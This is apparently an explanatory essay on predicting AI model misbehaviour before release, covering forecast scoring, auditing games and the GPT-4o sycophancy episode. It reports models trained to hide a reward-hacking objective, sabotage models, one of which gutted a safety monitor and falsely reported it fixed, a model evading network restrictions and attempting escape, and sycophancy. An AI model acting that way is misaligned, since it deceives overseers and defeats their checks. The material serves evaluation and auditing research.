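People usually express worries about a model too vaguely to score. Someone might say the chatbot "could get clingy with lonely users". If it later sends one slightly needy message, that person can claim they were right, and a sceptic can say nothing happened. A scorable version would read: "A user has spent 40 messages talking about a break-up and then writes that they are going to bed. In at least 10 of 200 such conversations, will the model's next reply urge them to stay?" Each participant answers with a probability.

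This version specifies the situation, the behaviour, the number of runs and the threshold. The number of runs matters because the result of a single conversation depends heavily on chance. The threshold should separate results that would lead to different decisions. If the team would delay a release for a rate of 10% but not for 1%, a threshold of 5% is sensible. If the true rate is very close to 5%, the answer will still be unstable, because 200 runs would produce at least ten cases only about 55% of the time.

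The question also needs judges. Two people who haven't seen the forecasts could check each reply against a written definition of "urging", with a third to settle disagreements. They should try the definition on a few old transcripts before anyone makes a forecast. Otherwise they might discover halfway through scoring that they disagree about whether "I'll be here if you can't sleep" counts, when it's already clear which forecaster each ruling would help.

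OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind for a method that replays past user conversations with a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also fixed the judge model's instructions and a measurement period of 7 to 21 days after release. They filed their forecasts on 6 March 2026 and revised them on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the predictions pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision. The revision was legitimate, but readers can judge that only because the team published both dates.

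A questionnaire like this can score only predictions about behaviours its writers thought of, so it also needs a question about everything else, such as "What is the probability that testing will reveal a harmful behaviour that fits none of the questions above?" Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 of the model's replies. They wrote rules for deciding whether a behaviour counted as new, and assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Their test of the prediction depends heavily on that assumption, because if nobody searches properly for unlisted behaviours, people who predicted there would be none will appear to have been right.

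The team can't tell where to look from a probability for "something else", so participants should also propose situations of their own after the exercise. These won't have forecasts yet, but colleagues who didn't take part can forecast the results before the team runs the tests. If those colleagues give the behaviour a 3% chance of appearing in a situation and it does appear, the exercise has found a blind spot. If they give it 40%, they were already uncertain, and the exercise has only added a useful test.

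### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability that the behaviour in each question would occur, and o is 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

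The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that a behaviour has a 20% chance of occurring can expect a penalty of 0.16 if they report 0.2, 0.20 if they report 0, and 0.25 if they report 0.5. For very rare behaviours, a logarithmic rule works better. If a behaviour occurs, the Brier penalties for forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are almost the same, but the logarithmic penalty is twice as large for the second forecast.

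Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might want to penalise underestimates more heavily, but he says this would encourage developers to exaggerate. If the squared error counts three times as much whenever the behaviour occurs, a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 43%, and the developer no longer knows what its staff think. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each forecast, or penalising people who consistently overestimate. It seems simpler to keep the scoring neutral and be cautious when acting on the forecasts, for example by running extra tests on anything above 5%.

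Discrimination is the average probability a forecaster gave to behaviours that occurred minus the average given to those that did not. The invented example below shows why both measures are necessary. Two groups make identical first forecasts of whether a behaviour will occur in each of five situations. One group then does a role-play exercise, while the control group spends the same time rereading the evidence. Both groups forecast again, and the tests show that the behaviour occurs in the first, third and fifth situations.

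| Forecast | 1 (yes) | 2 (no) | 3 (yes) | 4 (no) | 5 (yes) | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, before | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.302 | 0.18 |
| Role-play group, after | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.166 | 0.28 |
| Control group, after | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.218 | 0.23 |
| First forecasts plus 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.18 |
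| 0.6 for everything | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 |

The largest error in the first forecasts was in situation 1, where both groups gave a probability of 0.1 to something that happened, a squared gap of 0.81. After the role-play, the group raised its forecast to 0.4, which cut the squared gap to 0.36. Its forecast for situation 2 got worse, but its overall score improved from 0.302 to 0.166.

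Someone who knew nothing about the five situations and answered 0.6 for each would have scored 0.240, better than both groups' first forecasts. Their discrimination would be zero, because identical answers contain no information about where the behaviour will occur. A frightening exercise could also improve scores without changing discrimination. If it left participants generally alarmed and they added 0.2 to every forecast, their score would improve to 0.206, better than the control group's.

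Such alarm has some value, because the first forecasts were too low on average. But it doesn't help a team choose which situations to test, and it can easily make the forecasts less accurate. If the behaviour had occurred only in situation 5, adding 0.2 to every forecast would have worsened the Brier score from 0.062 to 0.126. An organiser should therefore include plenty of situations in which the model will probably behave well, because the most pessimistic forecaster will always score best if every situation reveals a real problem.

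### The control group

The control group, which only reread the evidence, improved by 0.084, perhaps because its members noticed something they had missed or thought longer about each question. The role-play group improved by 0.136, so the team can credit the exercise with only the difference of 0.052, rather than the whole 0.136. Chan's reference group could not serve as this control, because its members know less about the model than the developer does. A control group must have the same knowledge and the same amount of time as the group doing the exercise, and differ only in how it uses that time.

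The organiser should assign people to the two groups by lottery. If staff could choose, role-play might attract those who already worry about the model or enjoy imagining strange situations, and these people might have improved more in either group. A lottery makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Small groups will still differ by chance, and real groups will rarely start with identical forecasts as they do in the example, so the organiser should compare how much each group improves. Participants should write down their forecasts alone, and the groups should not discuss the questions with each other until everyone has finished.

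Another option is to randomly assign each person half of the situations to role-play and have them reread the evidence about the rest, so that each person serves as their own comparison. This needs fewer people, but what someone learns in a role-play about flattery may also improve their forecast about a situation they only read about, which would make the exercise look less useful than it was.

Five questions are far too few for a conclusion. If the model had behaved well in situation 1, the role-play group's advantage would have fallen from 0.052 to 0.012. If it had behaved well in situation 3 too, the control group would have scored better. The role-play group's squared error was smaller than the control group's by 0.13, −0.05, 0.11, 0 and 0.07 in the five situations. If role-play were no better than rereading, each of these differences could just as easily have had the opposite sign.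 The four nonzero differences have 16 possible combinations of signs, two of which give an average of 0.052 or more, so luck would produce a result this good one time in eight.

Williams and colleagues used a test of this kind, and their experience suggests that even nine questions are not many. They compared their forecasts with those of an older method on nine kinds of misbehaviour. Theirs were better on eight, and the probability of doing that well by luck was 0.6%. After they corrected a mistake in their calculations for the older method, their forecasts were better on only six, and the probability rose to 4.7%.

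The uncertainty in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The questions also have to be separate, because ten versions of one question about flattery give the team little more information than one. Similarly, twelve colleagues who role-play together and persuade each other of the same view are closer to one forecaster than to twelve, so a company would do better to run several small groups or combine the results of exercises on successive models.

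## Choosing who makes the predictions: staff, outsiders or other AI models

A developer can get predictions about its model from its own staff, from people outside the company, or from AI models, including the model in question. Staff know the most about how they trained the model, but they tend to share assumptions and may keep quiet about doubts when their colleagues are eager to release it. Outsiders risk less by voicing doubts, but they have less information to go on. An AI model can answer thousands of questions overnight, but the main worry is how accurate its answers are. Nobody seems to have compared how well all three predict the same model's behaviour. The best available evidence comes from company practice, from experiments in which people search for behaviours that others have hidden in a model, and from tests of AI forecasters.

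### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI has recruited outsiders to test its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company does this. OpenAI starts with open questions about the model and a list of areas to test, and the list determines whom it recruits. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power, while misleading images and biased portrayals of people mattered more for DALL-E 3. Recruits can be individual specialists, academic groups or organisations that offer red-teaming as a service. The right mix of ages, languages, countries and professions depends on the product.

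Testers can receive the model at different stages. An early version without safeguards shows the underlying risks and suits open-ended exploration, but it is harder to use and doesn't behave like the version the public will get. Later versions with some or all of the safeguards are closer to the public version, but only the released product matches it fully, and by then the public has it too. Someone who tests an early version and then predicts how the released one will behave must also guess what further training will change. According to Ahmad and colleagues, an interface like ChatGPT's encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen steers testers towards specific tasks. A tester using such a screen would be unlikely to find out how the model behaves late in a long, aimless chat.

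OpenAI's own teams generally choose the first areas to test. This is sensible because staff see early test results before anyone else and know in detail how the model was developed. They consider where new capabilities are likely, which subjects have caused trouble before and how people will probably use the product. But the company then recruits experts to match those areas, so its blind spots also affect who does the testing. If nobody at the company expects users to become attached to a coding assistant, it won't hire a psychologist to test one, and the chemist it does hire has no reason to raise the subject.

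Outsiders can partly correct this. Ahmad and colleagues report that outsiders help broaden the areas tested, and that testers on exploratory projects often get open-ended instructions. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which the paper gives as an example of a newly discovered risk. GPT-4's testers found that it could encrypt and decrypt text, which prompted OpenAI to study the ability further. A developer could learn more from outsiders by asking them to list the areas they would test before showing them the company's list. Any area that appears only on the outsiders' list may be one the company overlooked.

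OpenAI typically asks testers to record their prompt, the model's output, the type of problem, its severity and how they judged it. Ahmad and colleagues' list of these common elements doesn't include what the tester, or anyone at OpenAI, expected to happen. Without that, the records can't show whether outsiders anticipate behaviour better than staff do. Adding a field for testers to enter one probability before running the prompt would fix much of this.

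Ahmad and colleagues also argue that independent experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. That is probably true, but they acknowledge that testers often have research interests or other stakes of their own, and that early access may give them an unfair advantage. A tester who hopes to be invited back has some reason to please the company. Staff can also discuss material that legal or commercial secrecy sometimes prevents a company from showing outsiders.

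A rival developer is an unusual outsider because it knows how AI companies make their models, brings its own tests and has little motive to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI ran alignment tests on each other's leading public models, and Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. The models were already public, so the exchange came too late to prevent a surprise at release.

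### Searching for a planted behaviour

It is hard to measure how good testers are at finding problems when nobody knows how many problems a model has. An auditing game solves this by having one team train a model to have a hidden property, which other teams try to find without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. The model aimed for high scores from the system that grades models during training, whether or not its answers were what users wanted. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

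Marks and colleagues introduced the technique of making the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, and later auditors have copied it. A model trained not to disclose something as the assistant may still disclose it when it writes in another role.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents playing the same game. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic also used this game while developing them.

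The keys to winning were interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model, and a search engine for the model's training data. Staff can use both, but the four stages of access that Ahmad and colleagues describe for outside testers include neither. This suggests an outsider with only a chat window would struggle. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a different game in which human auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

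*AuditBench* gives a more complicated picture. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to reveal it. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

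| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied attempts to make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's reply had to start with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

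The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. In each, a second AI model writes varied inputs and the agent reads the results. The same techniques were no better than ordinary chat when agents had to write the inputs themselves. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, but slightly lowered it for all models trained with the stronger one. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

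One planted behaviour shows why variety helps. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Agents using ordinary chat rarely discovered this, presumably because they didn't think to claim that they worked there. Tools that look inside the model didn't help either. But when the agents had these models write users' messages, the models wrote messages in which users introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agents followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

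More information sometimes made the agents worse. Agents that read summaries of the automated red-teaming transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries. They found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat agents, but found its concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Outside testers who start by reading a long briefing from the developer could have a similar problem. In other runs, a tool's output clearly indicated the answer, but the agent missed it. For example, summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, and agents misread this as sycophancy.

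These agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, were fairly weak by current standards, and a person might use the same tools better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Anthropic tested one such person. The team trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

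He classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model, so his Brier score was at most about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample.

The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained odd but less harmful behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those the agent had rated as bizarre. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It made the monitor's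 detection functions return nothing and reported that the service was fixed. The audit needed both the agent's wide search and the auditor's judgement. Treutlein and colleagues point out that their saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so a subtler one might well have gone undetected.

### Why an unplanned behaviour is a different target

Success at these games is only limited evidence of foresight. Players can run the model as often as they like, so the games measure how well people search, whereas a forecaster has to commit to an answer beforehand. Players also know that someone may have hidden something, and the organisers know exactly what counts as finding it, but a developer looking for blind spots has no list of behaviours to check against. The red-teaming agent that Anthropic built for its Claude 4 models found seven of ten planted behaviours in a trial. In Claude 4 itself,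 it also found an unplanned tendency towards what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". But there is no full list of Claude 4's unplanned behaviours, so nobody can tell what share the agent found.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than those that emerge more diffusely from ordinary training, because narrow extra training alters a small and recognisable part of a model's internal workings.

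Planting a behaviour in a model can also make it worse in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published collections of models with planted behaviours. In one collection, they tested 80 models that followed a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. These models reached 85.7% of the original model's score on a test of conversation, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining them by comparing better and worse answers, instead of by copying examples, recovered much of the loss.

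The logit lens, a common interpretability tool, shows which words a model is leaning towards partway through its calculations. Across 19 models in the other collection, it revealed the planted quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of the original's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Severe damage to a model can therefore hide its planted behaviour by accident. Since planting can make detection either easier or harder, nobody can tell whether a success rate from an auditing game is too high or too low for real models. Wang and colleagues recommend checking each planted model for such damage before drawing conclusions from it.

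### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way for a developer to predict what a model would do in a situation is to describe the situation and ask it. The answer will usually be fluent and plausible. *Strangers to Themselves*, the study in which Llama predicted its own sycophancy worse than the average of other models did, tested such answers on 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. The tests measured how often a model did something, such as lying under pressure, in each of many conditions. The researchers compared several ways of predicting which conditions would produce the highest rates, scoring each by correlation, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is a useless one.

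| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer to the same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself after seeing its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model's answer after seeing those same results | 0.28 |
| Its answer about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
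| Its answer about AI agents in general after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about the specific model never gave better predictions than asking about AI agents in general. Even when a model could see the exact questions, its answers about itself matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched the behaviour of other models (0.27 against 0.25). The researchers conclude that the answers reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. Larger, more recent models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small one.

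The models' answers were also biased in their own favor. On the six sets of tests in which a high rate is harmful, they predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was about 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation. A developer that wants a model's opinion should therefore ask what a typical AI agent would do, and should not be reassured if the model says it would never act harmfully itself.

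The average of other models' measured behaviour is a strong baseline, but it works only where models behave alike. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56%. It was only about 4% for knowledge questions, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for tests of whether AI agents break policies they should follow. On one of those policy tests, the average of other models had a correlation of −0.09 with the target's behaviour, so it was useless as a forecast. This is where staff who know how they trained a model have the most room to contribute, though the study did not test any people.

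Training may help models predict their own behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned models on records of the models' behaviour, the predictions improved, but the training also changed how the models behaved, so the predictions partly described an earlier version. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a more successful attempt with Qwen3.6-27B. The team added a separate "observer" role, which answers questions about the assistant, and used further training to keep the assistant's behaviour steady. They evaluated the method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a case in which the behaviour occurred higher than one in which it did not. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

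The observer averaged 0.907 at detecting misbehaviour such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models scored only 0.684 and 0.647 after the same training, which suggests that sharing the assistant's internal workings gives the observer an advantage. Most of these tests, though, covered what the assistant had just done. The observer also learned to answer questions about future behaviour, but its high score does not show that it can predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

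### Forecasting misalignment from training data

An AI model can also forecast another model's behaviour by reading the data that model will be trained on. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a test of this ability with more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a type of failure, such as deception. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on those examples will make the failure significantly more common. An increase of this kind surprised researchers in the insecure-code experiment.

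The forecaster receives a definition of the failure with ten sample test questions, a description of the model that includes how often it already fails, the rule for deciding the outcome, and some of the training data. To determine the outcome, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and sampled 20 responses to each of 200 multiple-choice questions per failure. Each question had one bad answer. For the final test, they used the five most capable of their 17 models and training data that the forecasters had not seen before. The failure increased in about 22% of these cases.

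Leading AI models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a probability. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so some were no better than chance. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves scored 0.448.

A more structured method reached 0.801. It breaks the question into four numbers:

- how often this type of failure increased in earlier experiments
- how consistently the training data pushes towards this failure
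- how strongly the data pushes towards any failure at all
- how often the model already chooses the bad answer

An AI agent inspects the data, and another model uses the agent's report to give the data its two scores. A simple formula, fitted to the outcomes of earlier experiments, then turns the four numbers into a probability. The formula relies almost entirely on how strongly the data pushes towards failure of any kind, which fits the idea that narrow bad examples can corrupt a model's whole character.

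The method's Brier score was 0.134, a moderate improvement on the roughly 0.17 a forecaster would get by answering 22%, the share of positive cases, every time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, was given the same four numbers and ranked the cases almost as well (0.785). Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%, so its probabilities were inaccurate even though its ranking was good. Participants in a red-teaming exercise may well have the same weakness, and a developer could correct for it by fitting a similar formula to the participants' past forecasts.

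Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their method only on fine-tuning with sets of 1,000 examples, and that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect guide to behaviour in conversation. They also used the forecasts to remove risky examples from a real training set. GPT-4.1 gave fewer bad multiple-choice answers after training on the filtered set than after training on the full one, but the benefit in longer simulated conversations was too small to distinguish from noise. Like any questionnaire, the method also covers only failures that someone has already named.

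### Putting a group together

Staff are most useful for predicting how their model will differ from others, because they know about unusual training data or late changes that outsiders would not hear of. Outsiders are most useful before the questions are written, when they can suggest situations that the staff have not considered. AI forecasters suit long lists of well-defined questions, especially about the effects of new training data. The measured behaviour of similar models can serve as a baseline for predictions from all three.

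A mixed group can combine these strengths, provided its members write down their forecasts before they talk. There is a simple mathematical reason for this. If *n* people give probabilities pᵢ for the same behaviour, their average is p̄, and o is 1 or 0 depending on whether the behaviour occurs, then

(p̄ − o)² = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − o)² − (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose an engineer gives a behaviour a probability of 0.1, an AI forecaster gives it 0.3 and an outside psychologist gives it 0.5, and the behaviour occurs. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.517. The variance of their forecasts is 0.027, so their average forecast of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49. If the engineer is senior and speaks first, the psychologist may lower her forecast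 to 0.1, and if the group then settles on 0.1, its squared error is 0.81.

The equation also shows that variety alone isn't enough. An outsider who disagrees with everyone because she knows nothing about the model adds to the spread of predictions, but she can raise the average error by more. Averaging also preserves a mistake that everyone shares, as it did in the GPT-4o experiment. An organiser should therefore choose people who are likely to be wrong in different ways: someone who worked on the training data, someone who handles user complaints, an outside specialist and perhaps a tester from a rival company.

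Making forecasts privately also protects junior staff whose doubts their manager doesn't share. The group can then discuss the questions on which its members differ most, since one of them may know something the rest don't, and everyone can forecast again in private. Wide disagreement about a situation is also a good reason to test it early. The organiser can compare both sets of forecasts with the test results to see whether discussion made them more accurate. This is worth checking because there seems to be no published trial of such mixed groups on a developer's own model.

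A developer needs a long record of scored forecasts to do a good job of giving more weight to the forecasters who seem most expert. The formula in *Alignment Forecasting* kept improving as past cases were added, up to about 1,000. An exercise with 40 questions has too few cases for such a formula, so a plain average is safer until more forecasts have been scored.

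## Immersion: learning a model through long contact

Immersion is long, open-ended contact with a model. It is a form of what psychologists call perspective-getting, which means learning about another mind by asking or observing instead of imagining. OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff spend time with new models before release, but neither seems to have published what those staff expected the models to do.

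### What participants do

Company practice and the failures described so far suggest a reasonable procedure, though there is no standard one. Participants spend about a week using the version closest to release, both for their own work and for aimless conversation. Some sessions should run well past 50 messages, so that participants might see the kind of drift that Bing's users encountered.

Participants also read raw transcripts. Summaries are quicker to read, but in Anthropic's sabotage game they hid the evidence against two of the three saboteurs. When a model is new, most of the available transcripts come from its training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Another model summarised them and rated how surprising or worrying each one was, and several researchers read the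 summaries and related transcripts. They learned that Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes. It used the same technique in a separate test, in which an artificial user asked it to escape from a secured computer. Someone reading 500 randomly chosen training episodes would have had only a 22% chance of seeing an attempt, so it makes sense to have software select most of what people read and to add a random sample that shows them what is ordinary.

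Participants then study what the training rewarded. For each reward signal, they look at high-scoring and low-scoring replies and write down how a model could score well without doing what the developer wants. For example, if user ratings are one of the signals, praise may score better than honest criticism.

### Keeping a prediction log

A log turns these impressions into something a colleague can check. Whenever a timer goes off, the participant pauses before sending a message, writes down what the model will reply, and gives a probability that this is right. Without the timer, people would probably choose easy moments. Each prediction needs a clear yes-or-no answer, since "it will be friendly" is nearly always true of a chatbot. Here are four invented entries:

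| Situation | Expected reply | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shares a weak short story and asks for an opinion | Names at least one real fault | 0.90 | No |
| User wrongly disputes a sum | Keeps to the right answer | 0.80 | Yes |
| User asks about chest pain after 60 messages on other subjects | Recommends seeing a doctor | 0.95 | Yes |
| User is leaving a steady job to sell ice sculptures | Mentions a financial risk | 0.85 | No |

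The participant was right half the time, with an average confidence of 87.5%. The Brier score is 0.394, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Four entries are too few to judge anyone's skill, but both mistakes came when the user wanted approval. The organiser can turn that pattern into a scorable question: "In 200 conversations where a user enthusiastically describes a risky plan, will the model endorse the plan at least 20 times without mentioning any risk?" Colleagues who haven't seen the log then forecast the answer, as they would for any situation an exercise suggests.

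Participants can also use the log to check whether immersion is working. Suppose they are right 65% of the time in the first two days, with an average confidence of 75%, and right 70% of the time in the last two, with an average confidence of 90%. With 50 entries in each period, chance alone typically shifts the share of correct answers by six or seven points, so they have become more confident without clearly becoming more accurate. The final 20-point gap between their confidence and accuracy is much harder to explain by chance.

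For comparison, a colleague who has never used the model can read the same conversation up to the same point and predict the same reply. If newcomers do as well as participants who have spent a week with the model, the week did not improve the participants' predictions of single replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of hands-on testers sensing a problem that formal tests had missed. OpenAI published it a week after it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

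OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. In the later part of its training, the model writes replies to prompts, and OpenAI rates them using reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, then adjusts the model towards the replies that score well. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

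OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a new version given to a small share of users with the old one, users seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

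Experienced staff also ran what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", in which they spend a lot of time with each new model to get a feel for how it behaves. They rely on their own taste and their knowledge of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should act. Some testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

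OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these subjective reports, and it launched because users in the trial had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week.

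The company promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish fuller notes on each update, including known limitations.

### How much the testers had noticed

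Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, his comment on OpenAI's post, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is fair, but the testers' warning was hard to act on. OpenAI had set out to make the default personality feel more intuitive, so a report that the tone had changed could have meant that the update had worked. Colleagues would have known what to test if the warning had been "it agrees with bad ideas" rather than "it feels off."

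Besides launching or withholding the new version, the company could have shown the testers 20 pairs of unlabelled replies, one from each version, and asked them to pick the new version's reply in each pair. Someone who can't tell the versions apart has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Testers who passed could then have described how they could tell and written prompts to make the difference larger. This might have taken an afternoon and might well have led them to the word "sycophancy", though that is easy to believe in hindsight.

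OpenAI also gave the A/B test too much weight. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had added thumbs-up ratings to the training. A model trained to please users is likely to please them in a short trial, whether by helping or flattering them. If helpful and flattering models would pass equally often, the developer can't tell from a pass which kind it has.

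### Hits and false alarms

The case shows that experienced testers can notice a real change that a company's measurements miss, but not how often they do. OpenAI described the case after the failure, when it was easy to see what vague remarks about tone had meant. It has not published how many testers were uneasy, what they wrote or how they had felt about earlier updates. Their earlier reactions matter because unease isn't a useful warning if it comes from testers who feel uneasy about every update.

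The invented figures below are for two laboratories that have each released 40 updates, five of which turned out to have a serious problem.

| Testers' view before release | Serious problem | No serious problem | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A: uneasy | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Laboratory A: content | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Laboratory B: uneasy | 4 | 28 | 12.5% |
| Laboratory B: content | 1 | 7 | 12.5% |

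At both laboratories, testers were uneasy about four of the five updates that caused problems. At Laboratory A, a problem was 12 times as likely when testers were uneasy as when they were not, and investigating the ten updates that made them uneasy would have caught four of the bad ones. At Laboratory B, testers were uneasy about 32 of the 40 updates, and a problem was just as likely when they were content. The GPT-4o case could have happened at either laboratory, so it doesn't show whether testers' unease predicts problems.

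To fill in such a table, a laboratory would have to decide in advance what counts as a serious problem, and ask every tester for a verdict on every update before the other results arrive. It would also have to investigate some of the updates that worried nobody, and do so as thoroughly as it investigates the ones that caused alarm. Otherwise it would find more problems where testers were uneasy simply because it looked harder there. A laboratory that makes five updates a year would need eight years to collect 40, so it would learn faster by recording verdicts on particular behaviours.

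### What hands-on use found in 2026

Developers now report more about their own use of models before release, mainly in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of internal use exposing something that tests had missed. Anthropic held an early version back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff from several teams ran about a dozen kinds of checks. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that define it, and it refused. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

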